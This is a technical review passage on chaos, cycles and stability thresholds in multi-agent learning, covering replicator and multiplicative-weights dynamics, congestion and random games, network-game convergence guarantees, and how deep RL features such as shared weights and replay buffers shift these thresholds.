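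Forecasters care more about sensitivity to the starting point, which the Lyapunov exponent measures as the average rate at which a small gap between two paths grows. Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty (2021), in *Deciphering chaos in evolutionary games*, give an example for the map x′ = x + x(1 − x)Δ, which is the replicator equation with a time step of one round. Their game resembles snowdrift and has an equilibrium at about 45.1%. Two populations that start on either side of it, at 45.0% and 45.2%, are at 26% and 62% eight rounds later.

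Part of that divergence would occur without chaos, because the two populations start on opposite sides of an unstable fixed point. The Lyapunov exponent, about 0.39 along the whole path, is stronger evidence of chaos. At that value, small gaps grow by an average of 48% per round, so an error of one in a million in the starting share reaches 10 percentage points after about 30 rounds. Measuring the starting share a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 18 rounds.

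Long-run statistics can be predictable even when individual rounds aren't. If a typical path spends a definite fraction of its time in each range of x, and most starting points give the same fractions, a forecaster can predict them. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026) studies such distributions for multiplicative weights. In the snowdrift game above, average cooperation is exactly 70% in every row of the table, and it stays at 70% in the chaotic regime.

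*On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) calls a Li–Yorke chaotic system of this type "truly unpredictable". That is too strong, given the regular cycle at a = 18 and the fixed average. A proof of Li–Yorke chaos shows that irregular paths exist. To find out whether agents will follow them, a forecaster has to run simulations from many starting points and estimate the Lyapunov exponent.

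### Chaos in congestion games

The first proofs were for congestion games, in which agents choose among routes and each route gets slower as more agents use it. With two routes, the game has the same structure as snowdrift, because each agent does better by choosing what the others don't.

*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) analyses two agents choosing between two routes. The agents start with identical policies, so one variable describes both. When the routes are equally good, the example corresponds to a = 10 and b = 1/2. From almost every starting policy, the agents settle into a two-step cycle in which both choose the first route with a probability of about 86%, then 14%. When each user adds 1.4 times as much delay on one route as on the other, a = 24 and b = 3/4. In this case the paper reports a three-step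 cycle, and therefore Li–Yorke chaos.

These results depend on both agents starting with the same policy. *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (2018) describes the two-agent system as a map of the unit square, with its cycles and chaos on the diagonal, where both agents play alike. A short calculation shows that the agents won't stay on the diagonal if their policies differ at all. Each agent responds to the other's policy, so the gap between their log-odds changes by a(x₁ − x₂) per round, where x₁ and x₂ are their probabilities of choosing the first route. This change always has the same sign as the gap, so the gap keeps growing.

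In the two-step cycle at a = 10, a small gap between the agents grows by a factor of about 2.2 per round. A gap of one part in a million becomes large within about 17 rounds, and the agents then settle on different routes. Two separate players in a snowdrift game would likewise tend to split into one cooperator and one defector, even at learning rates for which the population equation is chaotic. The population equation is correct for self-play and very large populations. In a group of N agents who each respond to the average of the others, the gap grows only 1/(N − 1) times as fast, so the collective swings can last a long time before individuals specialise.

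Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, moved from two agents to a continuum of drivers. They write the rule with a parameter ε between 0 and 1, and the cost of a route is proportional to the number of drivers on it. The step size is then

a = N ln[1/(1 − ε)]

where N is the total traffic, so every fixed learning rate, however small, is too large for some amount of traffic. They prove that b attracts every mixed start as long as it is stable, and that the system becomes chaotic at large enough N unless the two routes are identical. Chaos also occurs with more than two routes and with costs that grow as a power of the traffic.

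They also prove that the long-run average of x is exactly b, whether the drivers settle, cycle or behave chaotically. The log-odds after many rounds equal their starting value minus a times the sum of the deviations x − b. Since the log-odds stay within fixed limits, the average deviation must approach zero.

The average therefore hides the instability, which has a real cost. In this game the equilibrium split is also the best possible one, so an analysis of equilibria alone would predict no loss. The average total cost is in fact

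optimum × {1 + variance of x / [b(1 − b)]}

With two identical routes and a = 10, drivers' total travel time is about 50% above the optimum. At very large a, nearly all of them crowd onto one route and then the other, and the total approaches twice the optimum. Over time, both routes take equally long on average, so drivers have no lasting reason to prefer either one, and the swings continue.

By the same calculation, the average payoff in a snowdrift game is lower by k times the variance. With the payoffs in the opening table, a population at the mixed equilibrium earns 1.67 per agent, and the worst swings could reduce this to 1. Average cooperation over time would stay at one third, so a monitor that records only that average would miss the drop in payoff.

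For some values of a and b, two stable cycles coexist. Chotibut and colleagues show a case with b = 0.61 in which the starting point determines which cycle the drivers reach. The cycles have the same averages but different total costs, so forecasting the cost requires knowing their basins of attraction.

Increasing N destabilises this game because each additional driver raises everyone's costs. In a snowdrift game with random partners, payoffs don't grow with the population, so adding agents leaves a unchanged. Stability depends on the product of the learning rate and the payoff scale, as *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) points out for a similar routing game. For example, measuring costs in minutes instead of hours has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 60.

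Reducing the learning rate ε during training helps if the payoffs stay on the same scale, because a eventually falls below the threshold. Chotibut and colleagues show that this can fail if the payoffs grow. If ε shrinks as 1/√n over n rounds, traffic that grows in proportion to √n is enough to keep the system chaotic forever.

### Rules that share a continuous-time limit but not an outcome

Several learning rules turn into the replicator dynamics as the step size goes to zero. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare three of them in a game where agents want to differ from their partner and earn nothing if they match:

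- Under selection, types reproduce in proportion to 1 + α × payoff. Computer scientists know this as the linear version of multiplicative weights.

- Under imitation, each agent observes a random other and copies its action with a probability proportional to how much more that action earns.

- Exponential weights is the version of multiplicative weights used above.

The table gives the results for two equilibria, with payoffs on a scale where a equals α. The threshold of 17.9 comes from the snowdrift example above.

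| Rule | Slope at b | If b = 0.45 | If b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 1/[1 + a b(1 − b)] | Always converges | Always converges |
| Imitation | 1 − a b(1 − b) | Unstable above a ≈ 8.1; three-step cycle at about 12.5 | Always converges |
| Exponential weights | 1 − a b(1 − b) | Unstable above a ≈ 8.1; three-step cycle at about 55.5 | Unstable above a ≈ 9.5; three-step cycle from about 17.9 |

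(A figure caption in the paper puts the first threshold for b = 0.45 at 22/9, or about 2.4. This is an arithmetic slip, since 2/(0.45 × 0.55) is 8.1.)

Selection always converges because it divides by 1 + α × the average payoff, which grows with α and keeps the effective step too small to overshoot. Imitation has the same slope as exponential weights, but above a maximum step size, an action's share would leave the range from 0 to 1. For any b below 1/3 or above 2/3, this maximum is below the step size at which the equilibrium would become unstable. For b = 0.7, the maximum is about 8.2. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos prove chaos under imitation for b between about 0.44 and 0.56, at step sizes close to the maximum.

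The map in Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty's example is the imitation rule with a = 11.84. Exponential weights with the same step size and equilibrium would produce only a regular two-step cycle. The replicator dynamics converge, so they show neither outcome.

Palaiopanos and colleagues had already found a similar contrast between the linear and exponential versions of multiplicative weights. They prove that the linear version, which multiplies each probability by 1 − ε × cost, reduces the expected value of the game's potential in every round until it reaches a fixed point. This holds for congestion games of any size and for agents with different learning rates, as long as the multiplier stays positive. Many authors treat the two versions as interchangeable, so a forecaster has to check which one a program uses.

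Changing the learning rule doesn't always remove the problem. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) reports chaos in a two-route game under projected gradient descent with a step size of 1. This rule changes the probabilities directly instead of multiplying them. In *The Emergence of Chaos in Population Game Dynamics Induced by Comparisons*, Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024) prove that for every two-action game of the snowdrift type, some imitation rule becomes chaotic when the time between revisions is long enough. The result also holds for a rule under which agents compare actions directly instead of copying others. They acknowledge that their first examples are artificial, but they also obtain chaos from a small modification of proportional imitation. These results show how widely chaos is possible, but they provide little evidence of how often it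 arises under rules that weren't chosen to produce it.

### Memory loss and chaos

The agents so far never forget, since their log-odds contain the sum of all past payoffs. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games*, add the memory-loss rate λ (they write σ), so that

ln[x′/(1 − x′)] = (1 − λ) ln[x/(1 − x)] − a(x − b)

They prove that for large enough a, the system ends in a two-step cycle from almost every start if

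(1 − λ)/(2 − λ) < b < 1/(2 − λ)

and is Li–Yorke chaotic if b lies outside this interval. With perfect memory the interval shrinks to the single point b = 1/2. At λ = 0.25 it runs from 0.43 to 0.57, and at λ = 0.5 from 0.33 to 0.67. Their diagrams for b = 0.4 match this. They show chaos at λ = 0 and, at much larger step sizes, at λ = 0.25, but only a two-step cycle at λ = 0.5.

Without forgetting, the unequal steps described earlier leave a surplus that builds up over rounds. Forgetting removes part of the surplus each round. If it removes enough, each step reverses the previous one and the alternation becomes stable.

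"Memory loss can prevent chaos", in the words of the paper's subtitle, but it also makes the equilibrium unstable at lower learning rates. The fixed point is now a quantal response equilibrium x*, where the slope is 1 − λ − a x*(1 − x*). This slope reaches −1 at a smaller a when λ is larger. For b = 0.4, the population stops converging at a ≈ 8.3 with perfect memory and at a ≈ 6.1 with λ = 0.5. More forgetting makes the behaviour past this threshold easier to predict, but it also removes the guarantee that x averages exactly b.

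### Calculating the largest safe learning rate

For one population using exponential weights without memory loss, the learning rate has to satisfy

α < 2 / [k b(1 − b)]

In the snowdrift game from the opening table, the limit on α is 3. A designer who knows the payoff scale k but not the equilibrium can use α < 8/k, which is safe for every b. Setting α to half the exact limit prevents overshooting near the equilibrium.

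Boltzmann Q-learners that update every action need a stricter limit than their learning rate suggests, because they divide their scores by the temperature. Their log-odds follow the memory-loss equation with λ = α and a = αk/T, so the condition becomes

α × [1 + k x*(1 − x*)/T] < 2

For the same snowdrift game, this requires α below about 0.25 at T = 0.1 and below about 0.03 at T = 0.01. An ordinary learning rate of 0.1 would therefore be too large at T = 0.01, where agents hardly explore. In a stag hunt, by contrast, a cooperative equilibrium that is stable in continuous time stays stable for every α below 1 under this rule, because agents who follow each other don't overcorrect. Large steps therefore don't change the collapse temperatures calculated earlier for the stag hunt.

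With more variables, one needs the eigenvalues of the continuous-time equation at the fixed point, before multiplying by the learning rate. If an eigenvalue is −p + qi, where i is the square root of −1, one discrete update multiplies the corresponding disturbance by 1 − αp + αqi. This is smaller than 1 in absolute value if

α < 2p / (p² + q²)

The learning rate must stay below the smallest limit set by any of the system's eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of −0.1 allows learning rates up to 20, but adding rotation, as in −0.1 + i, lowers the limit to about 0.2. If the real part is zero, as it is for the replicator dynamics in matching pennies, no fixed learning rate is small enough.

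The formula assumes that each update adds α times the right-hand side of the equation, at least to first order near the fixed point. Selection doesn't satisfy this assumption, which is why selection has no upper limit. If it is unclear whether the assumption holds, an analyst can differentiate the program's update numerically by changing each variable slightly at the fixed point, running one averaged update and recording the response. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix show whether the fixed point is stable.

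Passing the test guarantees convergence only from starting points near the equilibrium. In the two-action population above, a stable equilibrium attracts every mixed starting point, but larger games can have other attractors, so simulations from distant starting points are still necessary.

The test also depends on how alike the agents are. If they see the same payoffs but cooperate with different probabilities x, the average of x(1 − x) over the agents replaces b(1 − b). For a given average level of cooperation, the limit on a is lowest when the agents are identical. If half of them cooperate 90% of the time and half 50%, average cooperation is still 70%, but the limit rises from 9.5 to 11.8, because agents with probabilities near 0 or 1 respond less to each change in payoffs.

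## Chaos and instability as games and groups grow

Lowering the learning rate removes chaos caused by overshooting, but some games are chaotic even in continuous time. A continuous-time equation needs at least three variables to be chaotic. The standard equation for two agents with two actions each has only two variables, but giving each agent a third action raises that to four.

### Rock–paper–scissors

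Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer reported chaos of this kind in 2002, in agents with perfect memory playing rock–paper–scissors. Sato and Crutchfield extended the analysis to agents that forget. The winner of a round receives 1 and the loser −1, and each agent has its own payoff for a tie. In the game's only equilibrium, each agent plays each action a third of the time. The game is zero-sum if the two tie payoffs add up to zero.

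With perfect memory, the agents follow the replicator dynamics. If the game is also zero-sum, the product of all six action probabilities never changes. The product is largest at the equilibrium, so agents that start anywhere else never reach it. They can't settle on a single action either, because the product would then be zero. If ties pay nothing, the agents move in regular patterns. If a tie pays one agent 0.5 and the other −0.5, their starting probabilities determine whether they move regularly or chaotically. Sato and Crutchfield show two runs in which agent 2 starts with action probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%. The agents move regularly if agent 1 starts at about 30%, 5% and 65%, and chaotically if it starts at 5%, 35% and 60%.

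As long as no probability approaches zero, each agent's average policy over time is still predictable. It is exactly the equilibrium. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025) points out that this kind of chaos does not lower the agents' average payoff, unlike the chaos that fixed steps cause when agents share a resource.

Memory loss creates attractors. Sato and Crutchfield set the memory-loss rate λ to 0.01 and agent 1's tie payoff to 0.5, then varied agent 2's tie payoff from −1 to 1. The agents followed a limit cycle when agent 2's tie payoff was 0.025 and a chaotic attractor when it was −0.365. The largest Lyapunov exponent was positive over a substantial part of the range. When the game was nearly zero-sum, the agents could settle at the equilibrium.

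Linearising the equation explains why. The equilibrium is stable if the temperature λ/β exceeds roughly a sixth of the absolute value of the summed tie payoffs. In the chaotic example the sum is 0.135, so the threshold is about 0.022. With β = 1, the agents' temperature is 0.01, and a sum of about 0.06 is enough to destabilise the equilibrium.

### Learning in randomly drawn games

Rock–paper–scissors could be a special case. To find out how common such behaviour is, Galla and Farmer (*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, 2011) drew payoff tables at random, held each table fixed and let two agents learn.

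Galla and Farmer's agents use experience-weighted attraction, a rule that Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho developed to describe how people learn in experimental games. An agent keeps a score, or attraction, for every action and chooses by the Boltzmann rule. One parameter sets how much the agent learns from payoffs it would have received for actions it didn't take. It ranges from 0, where the agent updates only the score of the action it took, to 1, where it updates all scores equally. Galla and Farmer set this parameter to 1 and let payoffs accumulate and fade, which gives Sato and Crutchfield's rule. The ratio of memory loss to intensity of choice, λ/β, therefore again acts as the temperature.

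The other important quantity is the payoff correlation Γ, which measures how far the agents' interests agree. For two agents, it is −1 in a zero-sum game, 0 if their payoffs are unrelated and 1 if they always receive the same payoff. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, covered the whole range of correlations and added more players. Their map has these regions:

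| Payoff correlation | Low λ/β (long memory) | Near the boundary | High λ/β (short memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Many stable fixed points | Limit cycles, mostly if the correlation is weak | One stable fixed point |
| Negative | Chaos | Limit cycles | One stable fixed point |

In Galla and Farmer's simulations, each agent had 50 actions, so a path moved in 98 dimensions. The chaotic attractors had more dimensions when memory was long, and the most when the correlation was about −0.6, for reasons Galla and Farmer say they don't understand.

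Experiments with people suggest a pooled λ/β of about 0.03, which Galla and Farmer say could put human learners in the chaotic region. This evidence is weak because the experiments used games with only a few actions, the ratio depends on the units of the payoffs, and the fitted weight on forgone payoffs ranged from 0 to 0.94, so many people may not update all their scores equally.

The boundaries on the map are also blurred. Learning can behave differently on two payoff tables with the same correlation, and some runs look chaotic for a long time before suddenly settling. Sanders and colleagues counted a run as chaotic if it had neither settled nor begun to repeat after 500,000 steps, so they may have counted some of these metastable phases as chaos.

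### What the theory averages over

Both papers calculate the boundary of the region with one stable fixed point, using the generating-functional method from the physics of disordered materials. It averages over all payoff tables that could be drawn with a given correlation. When the number of actions per agent, n, is very large, this average reduces to one equation for the probability of a representative action. The equation represents the other agents' influence as random noise, whose strength must match the variation that the equation itself produces. If payoffs are correlated, the equation also includes feedback from the action's own past. The analyst then assumes a fixed point and checks whether small disturbances to it grow.

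With uncorrelated payoffs, the calculation fits on a few lines. Let q be n times the sum of the squared probabilities in an agent's policy. It equals 1 for an even mix and n for a pure policy. For N agents with T = λ/β, a fixed point has to satisfy

T² = q^(N − 1) / ln q

As q rises from 1, the right-hand side falls from infinity to a minimum and then rises again. The minimum is at q = exp[1/(N − 1)], where

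T = √[e(N − 1)]

Here e is 2.718. Below this temperature the equation has no solution, so learning can't settle in the way the theory assumes. The threshold rises without limit as N grows, which is why Sanders and colleagues conclude that the region with a unique stable outcome vanishes in games with very many players. (According to one of their figure captions, the boundary moves towards lower λ/β, but under their formula it moves towards higher values.) Two agents in a zero-sum game settle with any amount of memory loss, but with three or more agents even zero-sum games are chaotic at low λ/β.

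Simulations can test this only for small games, because a game with N agents and n actions each has N × n^N payoffs. Sanders and colleagues simulated games ranging from two agents with 50 actions each to five agents with four each. The predicted boundary was accurate for two agents. For five, it had roughly the right shape but was consistently too high, as expected from a theory that assumes infinitely many actions.

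The rising threshold also depends on a choice of units. Payoffs are scaled down as the number of agents or actions grows, to keep the theory well defined. If payoffs instead keep a standard deviation of 1, the equivalent temperature is λ/β divided by n^((N − 1)/2). The table shows both versions for uncorrelated payoffs. The last column converts q into the share of its actions that an agent effectively uses at the threshold.

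| Agents | Threshold in the paper's units | Threshold for 10 actions and unscaled payoffs | Share of actions in effective use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.52 | 37% |
| 3 | 2.33 | 0.23 | 61% |
| 5 | 3.30 | 0.033 | 78% |
| 11 | 5.21 | 0.00005 | 90% |

In unscaled units, the threshold falls as agents are added. An action's expected payoff then averages over so many combinations of the others' choices that all actions look almost equally good. The last column doesn't depend on the units and gives a more useful version of the finding. With many agents, the only stable outcome of this kind is one where everybody chooses almost at random.

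### Why a typical game doesn't settle a particular one

Galla and Farmer suggest that an analyst can predict how a game will behave from its place on the map, since any payoff table could come up in a random draw. But the map uses only the correlation of the payoffs, and games with the same correlation can have very different structures.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, for example, the correlation between the agents' payoffs is about −0.7, so the map predicts chaos for agents with long memories. Yet the same continuous-time equation has a single, globally stable fixed point at every positive temperature, because defection always pays more. The map does better for the stag hunt that pays 1.5 for mutual defection, where the correlation is about 0.15 and the game does have several fixed points at low temperatures.

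These games have only two actions, far fewer than the theory assumes, but larger social dilemmas are also atypical of the random games it covers. In a social dilemma, everyone gains from cooperation but each agent is tempted to defect, and randomly drawn payoffs for many actions would almost never fit that pattern. Neither Galla and Farmer nor Sanders and colleagues restrict their draws to social dilemmas. Their results show that chaos is common among competitive games with many actions, but not how common it is among social dilemmas.

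### Connections matter more than numbers

In the games that Sanders and colleagues study, every agent affects every other agent directly. Aamal Hussain and Francesco Belardinelli dropped this assumption in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (2023). Each agent plays a separate two-agent game with each of its neighbours in a network and receives the sum of the payoffs. The same averaging method gives a boundary that depends on the number of neighbours per agent, not on the total number of agents. For uncorrelated payoffs, the threshold is √(e × neighbours).

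In simulations, the temperature needed for all the games to settle stayed the same as the number of agents grew in a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, but rose in a fully connected network.

A boundary for typical games can't guarantee that any particular game will settle. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, provide such a guarantee. They prove that Boltzmann Q-learning, in the standard continuous-time equation, converges to a unique quantal response equilibrium from any start if every agent's temperature satisfies

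T > (number of neighbours) × (largest effect of one neighbour)

The second factor is the most that the payoff of any one action can change when a single neighbour switches actions. An alternative condition is

T > σ/2 × (largest number of neighbours that any agent has)

where σ measures how much interests agree. To find σ, one adds the payoffs of the two agents for each pair of actions and takes the operator norm of the resulting table, which is the most by which it can stretch a vector. In zero-sum games σ is 0, so any positive temperature is enough. If every connection has the same game, the number of neighbours can be replaced by the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every connected pair and a 0 for every other pair. This helps most in a star, where one central agent has many neighbours and the others have only one.

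The table applies this last condition to 15 agents. In the rock–paper–scissors game, the payoffs for a tie are 0.01 and −0.05, so σ is 0.04 (printed as 0.05 in the paper). In Shapley's game, a three-action game in which some learning rules cycle forever, σ is 2.

| Network | Largest eigenvalue | Sufficient T, rock–paper–scissors | Sufficient T, Shapley's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.04 | 2 |
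| Star | 3.7 | 0.07 | 3.7 |
| Fully connected | 14 | 0.28 | 14 |

In simulations of both games, the lowest temperature at which all ten starting points settled didn't change with the size of the ring, but it rose linearly with the size of the fully connected network and more slowly with the size of the star.

These results are consistent with those of Sanders and colleagues. In a fully connected network of N agents, everyone has N − 1 neighbours, and for uncorrelated payoffs the two thresholds are identical in the papers' units. The total number of agents matters in a fully connected network because each added agent gives everybody another agent to respond to, but it doesn't matter if the number of neighbours stays fixed.

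In a network game, payoffs from separate pairs add up, so an agent's total payoff varies more when it has more neighbours, even in unscaled units. In a single game among N agents, by contrast, expected payoffs average over combinations of choices and can become more alike. A forecaster therefore needs to know how payoffs combine as well as who interacts with whom. If each agent received the average payoff from its neighbours instead of the sum, the guaranteed temperature wouldn't rise with the number of neighbours, provided that every agent had the same number.

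The random-game threshold grows with the square root of the number of neighbours, while the threshold for the guarantee grows in proportion to the number itself. Random influences from different neighbours partly cancel, but the guarantee must also cover the case where they all push the same way. For example, in a ring with ten actions per agent and uncorrelated payoffs with a standard deviation of 1, typical games stop settling below T ≈ 0.7, but settling is guaranteed only from T ≈ 8.

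The guarantee also requires more exploration than simple games need. For two agents in the stag hunt that pays 1.5 for mutual defection, the first condition is T > 3, although the game has a single equilibrium at any temperature above 0.363. At T = 3 the agents cooperate about 47% of the time, which is almost random, so enough exploration makes the outcome predictable without making it cooperative.

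To recover more purposeful behaviour, Hussain and colleagues start with enough exploration to guarantee convergence and then reduce it. At each step they lower the temperature of the agent for which exploration distorts payoffs most, and they stop when the policies no longer settle. They report that this method brought agents closer to a Nash equilibrium in 500 random ring games with 15 agents and two actions each. In a stag hunt, however, this kind of schedule leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, which may be mutual defection.

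### Best-reply cycles as a quick test

An analyst doesn't need to simulate learning to get a first indication of whether agents will settle. Suppose two agents take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last action. They eventually reach either a pair of actions from which neither gains by switching or a cycle that repeats forever, as in matching pennies.

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, turn this into a score:

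(actions per agent on cycles) / (actions per agent on cycles + number of fixed points)

A game with one fixed point and one cycle in which each agent uses two actions scores 2/3. The score is a rough estimate of how often learning will fail to converge.

They tested it on 1,000 random games with 20 actions per agent, running six learning rules from 100 starting points in each game. The rules included the replicator dynamics and experience-weighted attraction with and without sampling noise. For every rule, the score explained more than 75% of the variation in how often learning failed to converge (a weighted R² above 0.75). When they replaced every best-reply payoff with 1 and every other payoff with 0, the score predicted these failures almost perfectly for all the rules except fictitious play, in which agents respond to the average of their opponent's past actions. Much of the original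 error therefore comes from near-ties, where an agent may choose an action almost as good as the best reply and so escape from a cycle.

The 75% describes averages over groups of games with the same best-reply structure, not the chance of classifying a single game correctly. According to the paper, the score can't give the exact probability of convergence for a specific payoff table. On average, convergence under two of the learning rules coincided only about 60% of the time.

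Cycles become common as games grow. With 30 actions and uncorrelated payoffs, 84% of games have at least one cycle and 36% have no fixed point. With only ten actions but a payoff correlation of −0.7, 97.3% of games have at least one cycle.

The three social dilemmas in the opening table all score zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents' best replies lead straight to mutual defection, and in the stag hunt and snowdrift games they lead to one of two fixed points. This agrees with the taxonomy of two-action games by Pangallo and colleagues, in which limit cycles and chaos occur in games like matching pennies.

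But a score of zero doesn't rule out cycles. In Galla's version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents choose among always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate, and the best reply to either of the other two is to always defect. The score is therefore zero, yet with moderate memory loss the learning equation has a limit cycle through all three strategies. Q-learners in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma can also oscillate at a high discount factor.

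The test can also wrongly indicate instability, because the score does not include temperature, which sets how much the learners explore. Enough exploration stabilises any game, including matching pennies. A high score is therefore best treated as a reason to simulate the learners at their actual settings.

### What a forecaster can still predict under chaos

The boundary of the chaotic region is the most useful forecast, because a designer can use it to avoid chaos. For a particular game, the eigenvalues at the fixed point determine when that point loses stability, and a condition such as Hussain and colleagues' gives a temperature certain to be high enough to prevent chaos.

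Some averages remain predictable inside the chaotic region. With two agents and perfect memory, the average policy is a Nash equilibrium as long as the probabilities stay away from zero. This holds because each action's expected payoff is linear in the other agent's policy, so averaging the policy also averages the payoff. The rule can fail in a joint game among three or more agents, because payoffs depend on products of probabilities and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. It also fails with memory loss, and the averages can then be found only by simulation.

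If agents forget, there is a limit to how strongly they can favour one action over another. Let D be the largest possible difference between the payoffs of two actions against the same choices by the others. At temperature T, one action can't be more than exp(D/T) times as likely as the other in the long run, however chaotic the learning is. With D = 2 and T = 0.5, the limit is a factor of about 55. At T = 0.05 it is more than 10^17, which is too large to be useful, and chaos tends to occur at low temperatures. In one of Galla and Farmer's chaotic runs, the probability of an action fell as low as 10^−72 between bursts in which the agent used it often.

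Payoffs also fluctuate in bursts. Galla and Farmer found long calm periods separated by rapid change, as in financial markets, and so did Sanders and colleagues. A forecaster who sees large swings can therefore expect more of them soon, even without knowing their direction.

No one can predict which actions agents will favour far in the future. If the attractor's dimension is low, an observer can make short-term predictions by finding past moments when the agents were in nearly the same state and seeing what they did next. This soon becomes impossible as the dimension rises, because finding a past state that matches to within a tenth of the range takes roughly 1,000 observations in three dimensions and 10^20 in twenty.

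Galla and Farmer also conjecture that some games are inherently unlearnable, meaning that any learning algorithm would end in high-dimensional chaos. Their simulations use only one learning rule, so they can't establish this. The guarantee for network games also counts against the broadest reading of the conjecture, since agents who explore enough always settle in those games, though perhaps on nearly random choices.

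## What deep networks add that the equations leave out

The equations describe agents that keep a separate score or preference for every action in every situation. A deep learner computes its scores with a neural network that uses the same adjustable numbers, or weights, for every situation. Deep Q-learning also adds devices that stabilise training, such as a buffer of past rounds. Each of these features breaks an assumption behind the thresholds in earlier sections. The table gives the likely effect of each feature, mostly inferred from the equations rather than measured on trained networks.

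| The equations assume | Deep learners often have | Likely effect on a threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update changes one score | Shared weights, so one update changes many scores | Moves it | Argument (experiments confirm the spill-over for single agents) |
| Agents learn from their partners' current behaviour | A replay buffer, which mixes in old rounds | Can create one in games like snowdrift | Argument |
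| Estimates of future reward are up to date | A target network, which holds them fixed for a while | Can remove the onset of oscillations | Argument |
| The learning rate is fixed | An adaptive optimiser, which rescales every step | Moves basin borders and the largest safe step | Proofs for zero-sum games, argument for social dilemmas |
| Agents observe the state | Only part of the state | Moves it or removes it | Theory and simulations without networks |
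| Agents learn independently | One network for several agents | Removes some and creates others | Theory and simulations, mostly without networks |

### Shared weights

In 2022, Tom Schaul and colleagues found that a single update of a deep Q-learner changes the preferred action in about 10% of the states in its buffer. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, study these side effects, which they call churn. If the network trains on one combination of situation and action, z, its score for another combination, z′, changes by approximately

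α k(z′, z) δ(z)

Here δ(z) is the temporal-difference error, and the kernel k measures how similarly the two scores depend on the weights. In a table of separate scores, k is 1 if z′ and z are the same and 0 otherwise. Tang and Berseth studied single agents. They reduced churn by penalising changes in the scores outside the training batch, which often improved learning.

To see what the spill-over could do to a threshold, one can put the kernel into Goll and colleagues' equation for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Let κ be the overlap between an agent's scores for cooperation and defection, on a scale where each score has an overlap of 1 with itself. Then

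dQ(cooperate)/dt = α [x δ(cooperate) + κ (1 − x) δ(defect)]

dQ(defect)/dt = α [(1 − x) δ(defect) + κ x δ(cooperate)]

As long as κ is strictly between −1 and 1, both errors must still be zero at a fixed point, so the fixed point remains at 23% cooperation for T = 1. But its stability changes, and the critical discount factor, above which the agents oscillate, rises from 0.75 without overlap to 0.81 at κ = 0.2 and 0.89 at κ = 0.5. The oscillations are caused by a lag in the score of the neglected action, and a positive overlap keeps that score closer to its correct value. A negative overlap lowers the critical discount factor.

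Overlap shortens metastable phases much more. For agents that start at 90% cooperation with γ = 0.8, an overlap of κ = 0.5 cuts the phase from about 38 million rounds to tens of thousands, because raising the score for cooperation also raises the score for defection. These figures assume that κ stays constant during training. In a real network, an analyst would have to measure it repeatedly.

Shared weights could also undermine strategies that depend on memory. Two Pavlov agents that nearly always cooperate train almost entirely on what follows mutual cooperation. If, through the shared weights, this training also raises their scores for cooperating after a partner has exploited them, they may stop punishing defection.

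### Replay buffers and target networks

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a replay buffer is riskier with several agents than with one, because the stored rounds come from old combinations of policies. One remedy is to store a "fingerprint" with each round, such as the exploration rate at the time, so that the network can distinguish old data from new. Another is to keep the buffer small, which *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Design in Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2025) recommends to reduce bias in independent Q-learning.

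Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, prove when a learner with a buffer follows a deterministic equation. Their agents have no network and play games without states. Each agent stores its last K rounds and calculates the average reward of each action, r̄(a), and the average over all rounds, r̄. In one version, it then updates its policy by

x(a) ← x(a) + α { [r̄(a) − r̄]₊ − x(a) Σ [r̄(b) − r̄]₊ }

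where the sum runs over all actions b and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. An action gains probability if it has earned more than average. Unlike in the replicator dynamics, this can happen even if the agent has almost stopped using it.

The cut-off at zero makes the buffer necessary. If an action is average, a small sample will sometimes make it look better or worse than it is. The cut-off discards the cases where it looks worse, so noise alone would push its probability up. A large buffer averages out the noise but contains older data. The proof therefore requires K to be very large while αK, which measures how far policies move as the buffer refills, is very small.

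Zhang and colleagues tested the method on matching pennies and on a biased form of rock–paper–scissors, with K = 1,000 and α = 0.00001. The learners' paths closely followed the equation and approached the equilibrium. When the payoffs of rock–paper–scissors drifted over time, the learners kept up much better than Cross learners. None of the games was a social dilemma. In a symmetric game with two actions, identical agents following this equation always shift towards the action with the higher current payoff, as they do under the replicator dynamics. The border between cooperation and defection is therefore the same under both.

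If αK isn't small, the buffer can create another threshold. Suppose a large population plays the snowdrift game from the opening table at T = 0.1. The agents use Boltzmann choice and update every action, but respond to the population's average behaviour over the last K rounds. Linearising the equation with this delay shows that the equilibrium is unstable when αK is between about 1.1 and 11. With α = 0.01, a buffer of 110 rounds is enough to start oscillations, because agents keep moving towards cooperation after too many others have done the same. A buffer of more than about 1,100 rounds stops the oscillations, since recent rounds then have little weight in the average. Above T ≈ 0.15, no buffer size causes oscillations. In the stag hunt, where agents gain by doing the same as their partners, the delay slows a collapse of cooperation but doesn't change the temperature at which it begins.

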